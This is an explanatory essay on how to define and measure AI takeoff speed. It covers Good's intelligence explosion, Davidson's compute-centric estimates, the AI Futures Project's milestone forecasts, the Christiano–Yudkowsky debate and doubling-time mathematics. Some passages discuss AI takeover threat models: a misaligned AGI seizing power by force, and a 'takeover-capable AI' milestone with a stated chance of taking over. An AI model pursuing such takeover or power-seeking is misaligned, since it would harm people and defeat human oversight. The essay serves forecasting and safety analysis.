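# Takeoff speed: how to define and measure how fast AI capabilities grow around and after human level

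## What takeoff speed means and what can be measured

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability, or somewhat below it, to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how quickly that happens, and how quickly the world changes along with it. It is separate from AI timelines, which concern when human-level AI arrives. For example, someone who expects human-level AI next year can still expect takeoff to last decades.

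The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its best-known passage, quoted in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He also guessed that this first machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

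Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the repetition in his argument implicit. One AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and each system is also better at designing AI than the last. The argument doesn't specify how fast this happens. A round of design might take an afternoon or ten years, and each system might be twice as good as its predecessor or 1% better.

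"Takeoff" became the usual word for this process, and its meaning has broadened. The *AI Takeoff* entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate, defines it as a single AI going from some threshold, often human level, to being capable enough to control the fate of civilization. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Matthew Barnett (2020) uses the word for more or less everything that happens to the world as powerful AI develops.

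Good's loop is now partly operating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic on the share of its research and development work that AI systems did on their own, with people supervising only at a high level. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

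Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can do. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that happens in the worker's brain. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the problem, choosing a plan and deciding on each movement.

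Others define human level differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions. One requires AI to match a typical worker in most professions, and another requires it to match the best human experts at virtually everything. The choice of wording can change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

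Superintelligence has the same problem. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines it in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the discussion, ended the takeoff at a level "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Surpassing all of humanity combined is much harder than surpassing the best individuals, so the same events make a longer takeoff by Bostrom's definition. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) calls both AGI and superintelligence "very slippery" and adds that it is hard to specify how "super" an intelligence is without naming real-world feats it should manage.

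### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double at that pace. For a yearly growth rate *g*,

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

World output, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, has recently grown at about 3% a year. At that rate it doubles in about 23 years. At 5% it doubles in about 14 years, at 20% in a little under four years, and at 100% in one year.

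Three patterns of growth come up again and again. Here each starts at 1, with one number per year:

- Linear: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Every year adds the same amount. The doubling time gets longer, since going from 1 to 2 takes one year and going from 2 to 4 takes two.
- Exponential: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Every year multiplies the total by the same factor, and the doubling time stays at one year.
- Super-exponential: 1, 2, 8, 64, 1,024, 32,768. The yearly factor itself grows (2, 4, 8, 16, 32), so the doubling time shrinks, from twelve months to six, then four, then three.

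Exponential and super-exponential growth both curve steeply upward on an ordinary graph, but only in super-exponential growth does each doubling take less time than the one before.

Ord also distinguishes a narrower class, singular growth, in which the curve would reach infinity at a finite date. If successive doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many of them fit within 24 months. The super-exponential sequence above never reaches infinity at a finite date, because each year holds only a finite number of doublings. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the model fits for a while, possibly over a huge range of capabilities, until growth meets some limit.

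### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is growth in what AI systems can collectively do as they approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is growth in their effect on the world. It starts when that effect becomes noticeable, which for the economy Davidson puts at about $5 trillion a year of added output. It ends with a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as economic growth ten times faster than before. Either takeoff would be fast if it took a month and slow if it took fifty years.

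A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but Davidson gives two ways for them to come apart:

- AI capabilities shoot up, while regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks keep advanced AI out of the economy. If those barriers give way gradually over many decades, the impact takeoff is slow.
- The delay before people adopt a new AI system gets shorter as the systems get better. The effects then bunch together, and the impact takeoff is faster than the capability takeoff. In the extreme case, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until a misaligned AGI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) suddenly takes power by force.

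Impact can also grow at different speeds in different areas. Military power, unemployment and technological progress each have their own bottlenecks, so a shortage of physical equipment might slow one and barely affect another. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably the more important question and the harder one to forecast, because more things influence it.

Some historical evidence supports a long gap. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They doubt that AI will show the same gap, since software spreads almost instantly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and sufficiently capable systems might help deploy themselves. If the gap is long, the fastest progress could happen inside a few laboratories while outsiders watching the economy see very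 little of it.

Much of the current disagreement about AI risk may stem from different views of how long AGI would take to transform the physical world. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think this transformation would take a very long time after that.

### Three families of measure

Most attempts to put a number on takeoff speed belong to one of three families.

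- **Time between milestones.** Choose a start and an end, say human-level AI and superintelligence, and count the days or years between them. Bostrom sorted takeoffs this way. The result is easy to grasp, but it depends heavily on the milestones, which Davidson admits are "pretty arbitrary".
- **Change in doubling time.** Compare how long successive doublings of some quantity take. The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied this to world output. Milestones drop out, but the quantity has to be one that can meaningfully double. World output can, whereas it isn't clear what twice as much intelligence would be.
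- **Speed-up over a past rate.** Count how many years of earlier progress now fit into one calendar year. Cotra proposes doing this for physical technology such as batteries, materials and robotics, and Chan and colleagues have the same kind of comparison in mind when they define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of advances into months or less. The answer is only as good as the estimate of the earlier rate.

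Different definitions of takeoff speed can disagree. If an index of AI ability has doubled every month for years and continues to do so, going from human level to a thousand times human level takes about ten months, which most people would call fast. But each doubling takes as long as the one before it, so progress is no faster than it was in the past.

### Fast, hard and sudden

The everyday labels cause more trouble than the measures do, since people use "fast", "hard" and "sudden" as if they were synonyms.

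"Hard takeoff", or "foom", comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Barnett's catalogue of definitions, it means that a single AI quickly becomes too competent for the rest of the world to control, and a soft takeoff is one where that doesn't happen. The economist Robin Hanson rejected hard takeoff because he expected capabilities to grow fairly evenly across many projects. But he also argued that AI could make the economy double in a matter of months, so a takeoff can be soft in this sense and still be very fast. LessWrong instead defines a soft takeoff by its duration, as one that lasts years or decades.

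The term "slow" is even more confusing because Bostrom and Christiano use it differently. Bostrom uses it to describe elapsed time. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, more than six times the recent rate, which few people would picture on first hearing "slow takeoff".

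Barnett (2019), in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, calls a takeoff continuous when progress stays roughly in line with past trends and no single project leaps far ahead of everything before it. Continuous progress can still be fast. Barnett's example is the generative adversarial network, a type of image-generating program. In 2014 these programs made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they made nearly photorealistic ones. The change came from a series of papers that each made small improvements and used more computing power.

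Barnett applies the same reasoning to Good's argument. By the time anyone builds an ultraintelligent machine, almost ultraintelligent machines will already exist, so the new machine's advantage over people and existing machines together should be modest. This seems a good reason to doubt that crossing Good's threshold would itself cause a jump, but it doesn't show how quickly the rounds of improvement would follow one another on either side of the threshold.

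"Continuous" is also an imperfect word, as Barnett later acknowledged. A mathematical function can be continuous and still climb almost vertically. Extrapolating from the past is also unreliable when the past contains accelerations. Someone in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous century's progress would have missed the industrial revolution.

A smooth takeoff may even end at an earlier date than a sudden one. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argues that AI contributes to AI research throughout a smooth takeoff, but contributes little until near the end of a sudden one. Davidson similarly argues that if the requirements for training AGI are the same, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because earlier systems did less to speed up progress. Raemon suggests saying "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and keeping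 "slow" for things that take a long time.

### Why the speed matters

Takeoff speed matters most obviously because it affects how much time people have to respond. Davidson expects some of the most useful safety research to happen on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous, and a fast takeoff shortens the period in which such systems exist. Some defences also can't move as fast as software. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but, as Chan and colleagues note, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer each vaccine dose.

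The takeoff speed people expect therefore affects what is worth doing now. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that people who expect a slower takeoff should focus less on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on being able to steer government and corporate policy.

Takeoff speed also matters because it affects whether people get warning signs. If each AI system is only a little more capable than the last, people can see moderately powerful systems go wrong and learn from it. Ord worries that AI-driven research would make the jump between releases large enough to remove that chance.

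Speed also affects who ends up with power. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival leads by a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and by a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. Chan and colleagues fear that such rapid growth could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, though they acknowledge that the spread of the technology to others might preserve some balance. Gradual progress can also create a large advantage. Barnett gives the example of rifles, which improved bit by bit over decades and still gave the countries that could make them a large advantage over those that couldn't.

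Calendar time may be the wrong measure of takeoff speed if what matters is time to respond. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, an essay from a 2019 summer program at MIRI, imagines reaching human-level AI by simulating people who keep their concern for humanity. The simulated people could think and work so much faster that a takeoff of a few days might leave plenty of time for careful work. The essay proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful safety work humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. It offers only rough proxies for this, such as the number of AI safety papers published in between, and nobody knows how many papers would be enough.

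## Time between two milestones

Counting the time between two milestones is the oldest way to measure takeoff speed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counted from human-level AI to superintelligence and sorted the possible answers into three bands:

- **Fast:** minutes, hours or days.
- **Moderate:** months or years.
- **Slow:** decades or centuries.

The bands differ in how much time people have to respond. In a fast takeoff nobody has time to deliberate, so the outcome depends on preparations made beforehand. In a slow one, governments can argue, pass laws and correct their mistakes. The bands have gaps (six weeks is neither fast nor moderate), and they are too coarse to distinguish the sides in current disagreements. Davidson and the AI Futures Project, for example, fall in the same band because both expect months or years.

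### From 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. This period starts much earlier than Bostrom's and ends roughly where his begins. Davidson thinks the bigger disagreement is about how long the world will have AI that falls short of human level but already matters enormously.

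A percentage of tasks means little until each task has a weight. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* weights them by pay:

weight of a task = total pay people earn while doing it / total pay people earn

Suppose an economy has two workers, a lawyer paid $90 an hour and a clerk paid $30, who each work 40 hours a week. Together they earn $4,800 a week. If the clerk spends every hour filing, filing takes up half of all hours worked but has a weight of only 25%, because it accounts for $1,200 of the weekly pay. Davidson fixes the weights at 2020 values, so later changes in wages don't move the milestones, but the measure ignores new kinds of work that appear after 2020.

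"Readily" adds two conditions. Organizations must be able to profit from doing the engineering and reorganizing their work so that AI can do the task, and they must be able to finish within a year if they make it a priority.

"Automate" adds a third condition, enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone doing the task. If an AI can perform half of all tasks but the world's chips can run only one copy, it can automate almost none of them. The definition doesn't require anyone to deploy the AI, so this is a measure of capability takeoff.

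The definition leaves out cost. Davidson justifies this with a rough calculation from chip prices at the time. A chip that rented for about $1 an hour did around 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a standard estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵, so a brain's worth of computation cost about $10 an hour. Davidson acknowledges that the first AI able to do some valuable task might still be very expensive to run. In that case, the date when automation becomes profitable would be more meaningful.

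The threshold is 20% because a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, could trigger a 5% milestone, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. Twenty percent corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year, since the world economy produces about $100 trillion and about half of that goes to workers. In 2023 Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

### Distance divided by speed

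Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the AI at the end than the AI at the start. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a developer learns to train the same system with half the computation, the same chips now supply twice the effective compute. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run:

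effective compute = money spent × computation per dollar × software efficiency

Since the three quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add.

The *Takeoff speeds report* works through an example. Suppose that, with 2020 algorithms, some weaker AI would take 10³⁰ operations to train and AGI would take 10³⁶. The gap is a factor of a million. Suppose also that spending grows at 30%, computation per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%. The total is 110%, and

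time = ln(1,000,000) / 1.10 = 13.8 / 1.10 ≈ 12.6 years

The 110% is a continuous rate, meaning growth compounds at every instant instead of once a year. It multiplies effective compute by e^1.1, or about 3, every year. Mistaking it for ordinary annual growth (a factor of 2.1 per year) would give 18.6 years.

At a constant 110%, each extra factor of ten in the gap adds about 2.1 years to takeoff. Davidson's best guess for the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks was a factor of 10,000, but he considered any factor from 10 to 100 million plausible. Across that range, takeoff would last from about 2 to 17 years.

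The gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them could be wide or narrow. AI might learn the easiest 20% of tasks from feedback that arrives within a second, while AGI might have to learn from projects that take a year to succeed or fail. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the gap could exceed a factor of 30 million. But companies may find it so awkward to hand over part of a job that AI can't readily automate 20% of tasks until it is close to automating all of them.

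The speed won't stay constant either. Davidson's estimate changed as the model became more detailed:

- With a gap of 10,000 and effective compute growing about tenfold every two years, takeoff takes 8 years.
- A more careful treatment of human investment, with more of its bottlenecks, raises this to about 12 years.
- Letting AI automate part of the research on software and chips, and part of the wider economy, cuts it to about 5 years.
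- Running the model many times with different plausible inputs gives a median of about 3 years.

The last drop has two causes. If AGI is easy to train, the gap can't be very large, which rules out some of the longest takeoffs. AI research may also be easier to automate than other work, in which case AI is already speeding up its own development at the first milestone.

AI's contribution to its own progress makes the biggest change, shortening the estimate from 12 years to 5. An estimate that extended only the human-driven trend would be more than twice as long for the same milestones and the same gap.

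### Davidson's probabilities in 2023

Davidson then used his judgment to adjust the model's results to allow for sudden breakthroughs and for delays in training and deploying AI. The probabilities were "massively in flux" at the time and are now mainly of historical interest.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter than this | Tasks in the general economy | Tasks in software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
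| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

Takeoff is longer when Davidson counts research tasks because the measured period starts earlier, before AI has sped up research very much. Davidson also guessed that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year, because software efficiency was already doubling about once a year and AGI would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten.

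According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. With the newer data, his model's median date for AGI moves from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift doesn't indicate how long takeoff would last.

### Other start and end points

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also considers several other milestones:

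- **AI's added value rising from 2 times to 10 times.** Compare the cognitive work that people and AI do together with what people would do using no AI developed after 2020. The clock starts when the total is twice as high and stops when it is ten times as high. People and AI depend on each other's work, so it's hard to divide the credit between them, and this measure doesn't require anyone to try. It also doesn't single out human level as special.
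- **World economic growth rising from 5% to 20% a year.** Davidson takes 5% as a sign that something very unusual is happening and 20% as a pace at which people would struggle to keep up. Growth from recovery after a war or disaster doesn't count.
- **The date when 10 billion AGIs can run.** This is an end point that can go with various starts. It requires both a trained AGI and enough chips for all the copies. Ten billion AGIs would together think much more than humanity does, partly because they don't sleep, retire or spend years at school. In Davidson's model this date usually comes less than two years after the first AGI.

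The model can't calculate some of the more useful intervals. For example, Davidson suggests measuring from when AI convinces more than 30% of world leaders that it will be transformative to when AI gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else. This interval is much closer to what a government would want to know, but nobody has a good way to convert "convinces world leaders" into an amount of effective compute.

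### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project uses more intermediate milestones and defines most of them by what AI can do in AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses four. It accompanies *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of how superintelligence might arrive.

- **Superhuman coder (SC):** AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Using 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.
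- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** AI that meets the same standard for the whole job of the best researcher, including deciding which experiments are worth running.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR):** AI that is vastly better than the best human researchers. The step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large as the step from the company's median researcher to the best one.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** AI that exceeds the best human professional at every cognitive task, by twice as much as the best professional exceeds the median one.

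Their forecast assumed that SC would arrive in March 2027, as it does in the scenario, and that the computing power used for training wouldn't increase.

| Milestone | Median arrival date | Research time to the next milestone without AI's help | How much AI speeds up software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 times |
| SAR | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
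| SIAR | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| ASI | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

The 4, 19 and 95 years are estimates of how long human researchers would take on their own, not predictions of calendar time. Kokotajlo and Lifland, like Davidson, divide a distance by a speed, but they measure distance in years of human research instead of effective compute. Four years of research takes about ten months at 5 times the human pace and about two months at 25 times. Their simulation raises the speed gradually from 5 to 25 times and gives a median of 0.3 years from SC to SAR.

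The median time from SC to ASI is 13 months. The 80% range for the arrival of ASI runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. According to a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

Subtracting one date from the other gives the correct gap of 13 months here because the forecast holds the SC date fixed. When both dates are uncertain, subtracting their medians can give the wrong answer. For example, suppose SAR and ASI are equally likely to arrive in 2027 and 2032, in 2029 and 2030, or in 2033 and 2034. The median dates are 2029 for SAR and 2032 for ASI, three years apart, but the median gap is one year because the gap is one year in two of the three cases.

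### How the forecasts changed

In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with a more detailed model and revised the milestones. The first milestone in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* is the automated coder (AC), which can replace a company's entire coding staff but doesn't have to be as fast or cheap as SC. The update also adds top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

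In the update, Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow AC within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. The model's figures were 26% and 43%. Lifland raised them mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

Most of the figures that attracted attention were arrival dates. Several newspapers compared the year in the *AI 2027* scenario with the AI Futures Project's later medians and reported a large delay. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the single most likely year, not the median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI (by which the group means TED-AI) was 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, these had moved to December 2030 and January 2035.

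A later date for the first milestone does not imply a slower takeoff. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AC was about a year and a half later than the model's, but Lifland's median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier. Lifland therefore expected a faster takeoff than the model predicted, with less time between the two milestones.

The dates moved earlier again during 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast slightly earlier dates but a slower takeoff, because the model now included the time it takes to train a new AI system after researchers find a better algorithm.

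The August update also shows how much the estimates of these gaps depend on judgment. Halstead capped the time from AC to TED-AI at two, five or ten years in some simulations, to allow for AI's effect on chip production, and left it uncapped in others. Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations to allow for unknown delays. The forecasts assume progress at the fastest technically feasible pace, so deliberate slowdowns by companies or governments would lengthen the gaps.

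The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think SAR will likely arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

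These are arrival dates too, but they also imply a minimum chance that the gap is short. When the update came out, SAR hadn't arrived and less than 14 months remained before 2028. If TED-AI arrives before 2028, and SAR arrives no later than TED-AI, the gap between them must be under 14 months. The forecasts therefore imply at least a 35–65% chance of a gap that short.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to this step because METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and so bears on when SAR arrives. Many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time think the delay comes after SAR, for example because AI developers will need to collect data in fields outside AI research. METR's findings give them no reason to change that view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI because a company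 can use SAR to build better AI, but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Tadepalli's objection seems right to me as a point about evidence, because we can't infer from faster progress towards SAR how much of the remaining work an AI researcher can do from inside a data centre.

### Are the end points arbitrary?

The main objection to this kind of measure is that the result depends on which milestones are chosen. In Davidson's forecasts, the same beliefs about the future gave a median takeoff of three years when counting tasks across the economy and five years when counting research tasks. The final economic milestone also differs between Davidson's summary, which uses 30% growth, and the full report, which uses 20%.

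The choice of start usually matters more than the choice of end, because when progress accelerates, most of the time falls near the beginning. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from performing 20% of tasks to 100%, but less than one more year to reach superintelligence. Moving the end far beyond human level would therefore add fairly little time, while moving the start back to 5% of tasks could add years.

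One reply is that people can choose milestones for their strategic meaning, so the choice doesn't have to be arbitrary. Greenblatt and Mallen do this with "takeover-capable AI", which they define as AI that would have more than a 25% chance of taking over, alone or with human allies, if nobody else had powerful AI. The definition also requires that no plausible intervention on known human institutions could prevent the takeover. They intend it to mark the point at which states should worry that AI could undermine their sovereignty.

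Greenblatt and Mallen's second milestone is AI labour raising the production of computing power more than tenfold above its existing trend. Developers would have to work with chip manufacturers and build new factories, which would take time, make AI's importance obvious to outsiders and give other companies and countries some influence over what happens. Greenblatt and Mallen therefore ask whether takeover-capable AI will arrive before this expansion. If AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, they think there is about a 75% chance that takeover-capable AI could arrive first and about a 60% chance that it actually will.

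A government can use the order of the two events, but not the interval between two percentages of tasks, to judge whether it can rely on a visible industrial build-up as a warning.

But a strategically meaningful milestone can still be imprecise. A commenter on Greenblatt and Mallen's post argued that existing AI might already qualify. If an AI company or a rival state knew that nobody else would ever have powerful AI, it could keep developing its own and might well end up with a 25% chance of taking over. The AI would then meet the milestone mostly because others had no powerful AI, and very little because of its own abilities. The commenter suggested asking instead when it would be catastrophic for an adversary to steal the AI, or for the AI to seek power without anyone controlling it.

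One author agreed that the definition was "problematic" but found these alternatives even harder to reason about. The author then suggested calling AI takeover-capable once plausible interventions within a few months could no longer stop it. The commenter asked what would count as a plausible intervention against a country like China, and the question went unresolved.

Using takeover-capable AI to measure speed is also difficult because whether an AI could take over depends partly on how vulnerable the world is. If governments improve their security, the milestone moves to a later date even though AI is progressing just as fast. That is reasonable for estimating how much time is left to prepare, but it's a problem for comparing how quickly AI improves in two scenarios.

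The reply answers only part of the objection. It gives a reason to prefer some milestones over others, but the most important ones are often the hardest to date. A model can calculate when AI reaches each of Davidson's percentages, but nothing in particular happens at 20%.

Even with perfectly chosen milestones, the time between them doesn't show how progress was spread over that period. Suppose two takeoffs each last three years. In one, AI improves at a steady rate, while in the other it improves slowly for 33 months and makes most of its progress in the last three months. People in the second case would have far less time to react once progress became dramatic.

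## The ratio between successive doubling times of world output

Comparing successive doubling times of world output shows how gradually growth speeds up during a takeoff. If the world economy doubles in 24 years, then in 12, then in 6, people live through several stages of faster growth before the fastest one. If it instead doubles in 24 years and then in one year, they go straight from ordinary growth to an unprecedented pace.

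Christiano's 2018 definition of a slow takeoff requires world output to complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, and so on.

The order matters because output also doubles over any four years of growth that include a one-year doubling. If output goes from 100 to 103, 106, 109 and then 218, it more than doubles in four years, but almost all of the increase comes in the last year, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. If output instead goes from 100 to 119, 142, 168 and 200 over four years, and then to 400 in the fifth, the takeoff is slow.

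A slow takeoff can still be over quickly. In the second example, growth rises from its normal rate to 100% a year within five years.

### Why "slow" means more change before superintelligence

Christiano's main claim is that weaker AI will probably have transformed the world by the time superintelligence arrives. He calls this a slow takeoff, but says it means AI has a larger impact sooner than in a fast one. In a fast takeoff, which he thinks is less likely, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, and weaker AI matters little compared with the first AGI.

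Yudkowsky objects to the word "sooner" in a commentary on this argument (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The impact comes sooner relative to superintelligence, but the two views needn't agree on when superintelligence arrives. For example, in one world nothing unusual might happen until superintelligence arrives in 2035, while in another, growth reaches 19% in 2036 and superintelligence arrives in 2041. People in the second world get five years of warning, but they see the first dramatic effects a year later than people in the first.

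Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff has two premises:

- Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
- The slightly worse AI would also transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

If AI that can raise growth to 50% a year comes several years before AI that can raise it to 100%, world output will complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling.

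Yudkowsky grants that people can always find some precursor afterwards, but rejects the second premise. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the effect on the world.

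Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so it could easily have missed a simple change that would have made them much better at both. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so they are less likely to miss such a change. Yudkowsky answers that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can add abilities in many fields at once. Developers might find a change like that before weaker AI has had time to spread through the economy.

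*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* applies the chimpanzee comparison to Christiano's definition. About seven million of the 500 million years of animal evolution separate chimpanzees from humans. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the economy, so going from there to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff. The essay's author calls the comparison "forced" and thinks Christiano's reply is a good reason not to give the analogy much weight.

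The main disagreement is over whether the usefulness of AI rises roughly in step with its abilities or stays low until they cross some threshold. There are examples on both sides. Chess programs improved gradually over decades, while AlphaGo broke the trend in Go and, in Yudkowsky's view, needed very little new technology to do so. Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

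### Davidson's ratio

Christiano's test has only two outcomes. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* turns it into a number by dividing each doubling time by the next one:

doubling-time ratio = length of one doubling / length of the next doubling

If successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow, and doesn't label those in between.

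The lower threshold comes from Christiano, whose best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2. Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* (2017) gives an illustrative sequence in which the economy doubles in 20 years, then 10, 5, 2, 1 and half a year. The 20-year doubling ends in 2025 and the half-year doubling in June 2043, but Christiano had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

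Davidson's own best guess in 2023 was less smooth, with a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition, followed by ratios slightly below 2. Davidson also gave more than a 20% chance to a very fast takeoff, with a ratio above 8, and thought a slow one, with every ratio below 2, was plausible.

Christiano's test and Davidson's ratio can disagree in both directions.

- **Slow by the test, fast by the ratio.** Davidson's own example is a borderline case. The eight-year doubling comes before the two-year one, and the two-year doubling comes before the one-year one, so the sequence passes Christiano's test at both lengths. It also contains a ratio of 4. A clearer case is an economy that doubles in 20 years, then 4, then 12 because of a long slump, then 1. The four-year doubling makes the takeoff slow by Christiano's test, even though the last ratio is 12.
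- **Fast by the test, not by the ratio.** Suppose output doubles every six years and then abruptly starts doubling every year. In the four years before the switch it grows by only 59%, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. If the switch comes at the end of a doubling, the ratio is 6, which is also fast. But if it comes halfway through, the first half of that doubling takes three years and the second half takes six months. The doubling times are then 6, 3.5 and 1 years, and the ratios are 1.7 and 3.5.

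The second kind of disagreement arises because the ratio depends on when someone starts counting doublings. Christiano's test avoids this by considering every interval. But a drop in doubling time from 5 years to 1 and a drop from 50 years to 1 both fail the test, while the ratio distinguishes them.

### Calculating the ratio for accelerating growth

A simple model of accelerating growth makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

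growth rate = *c* × *Y*^*e*

Here *Y* is output, *c* is a constant, and *e* is how strongly the growth rate depends on output. If *e* is 0, the growth rate is constant, so output grows exponentially. If *e* is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

To find the ratio, compare the doubling from 1 to 2 with the doubling from 2 to 4. At every stage of the second doubling, output is twice what it was at the matching stage of the first, so the growth rate is 2^*e* times as high. The economy passes through the same stages 2^*e* times as fast. Therefore

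doubling-time ratio = 2^*e*

The same reasoning applies to the doubling from 4 to 8 and every later one, so the ratio stays constant. It also shows when growth would become infinite. If the next doubling takes *T* years, the one after it takes *T*/2^*e*, and so on. Adding up infinitely many doublings gives

time left = *T* / (1 − 2^−*e*)

This is finite for any *e* above 0. The table assumes that the next doubling takes 20 years.

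| *e* | Ratio | Years until output would be infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 68 |
| 1 | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 27 |

Davidson's two thresholds therefore correspond to *e* = 1 and *e* = 2. Davidson forecasts a few ratios of 3 or 4 and then ratios below 2, which means *e* would start between about 1.6 and 2 and later fall below 1.

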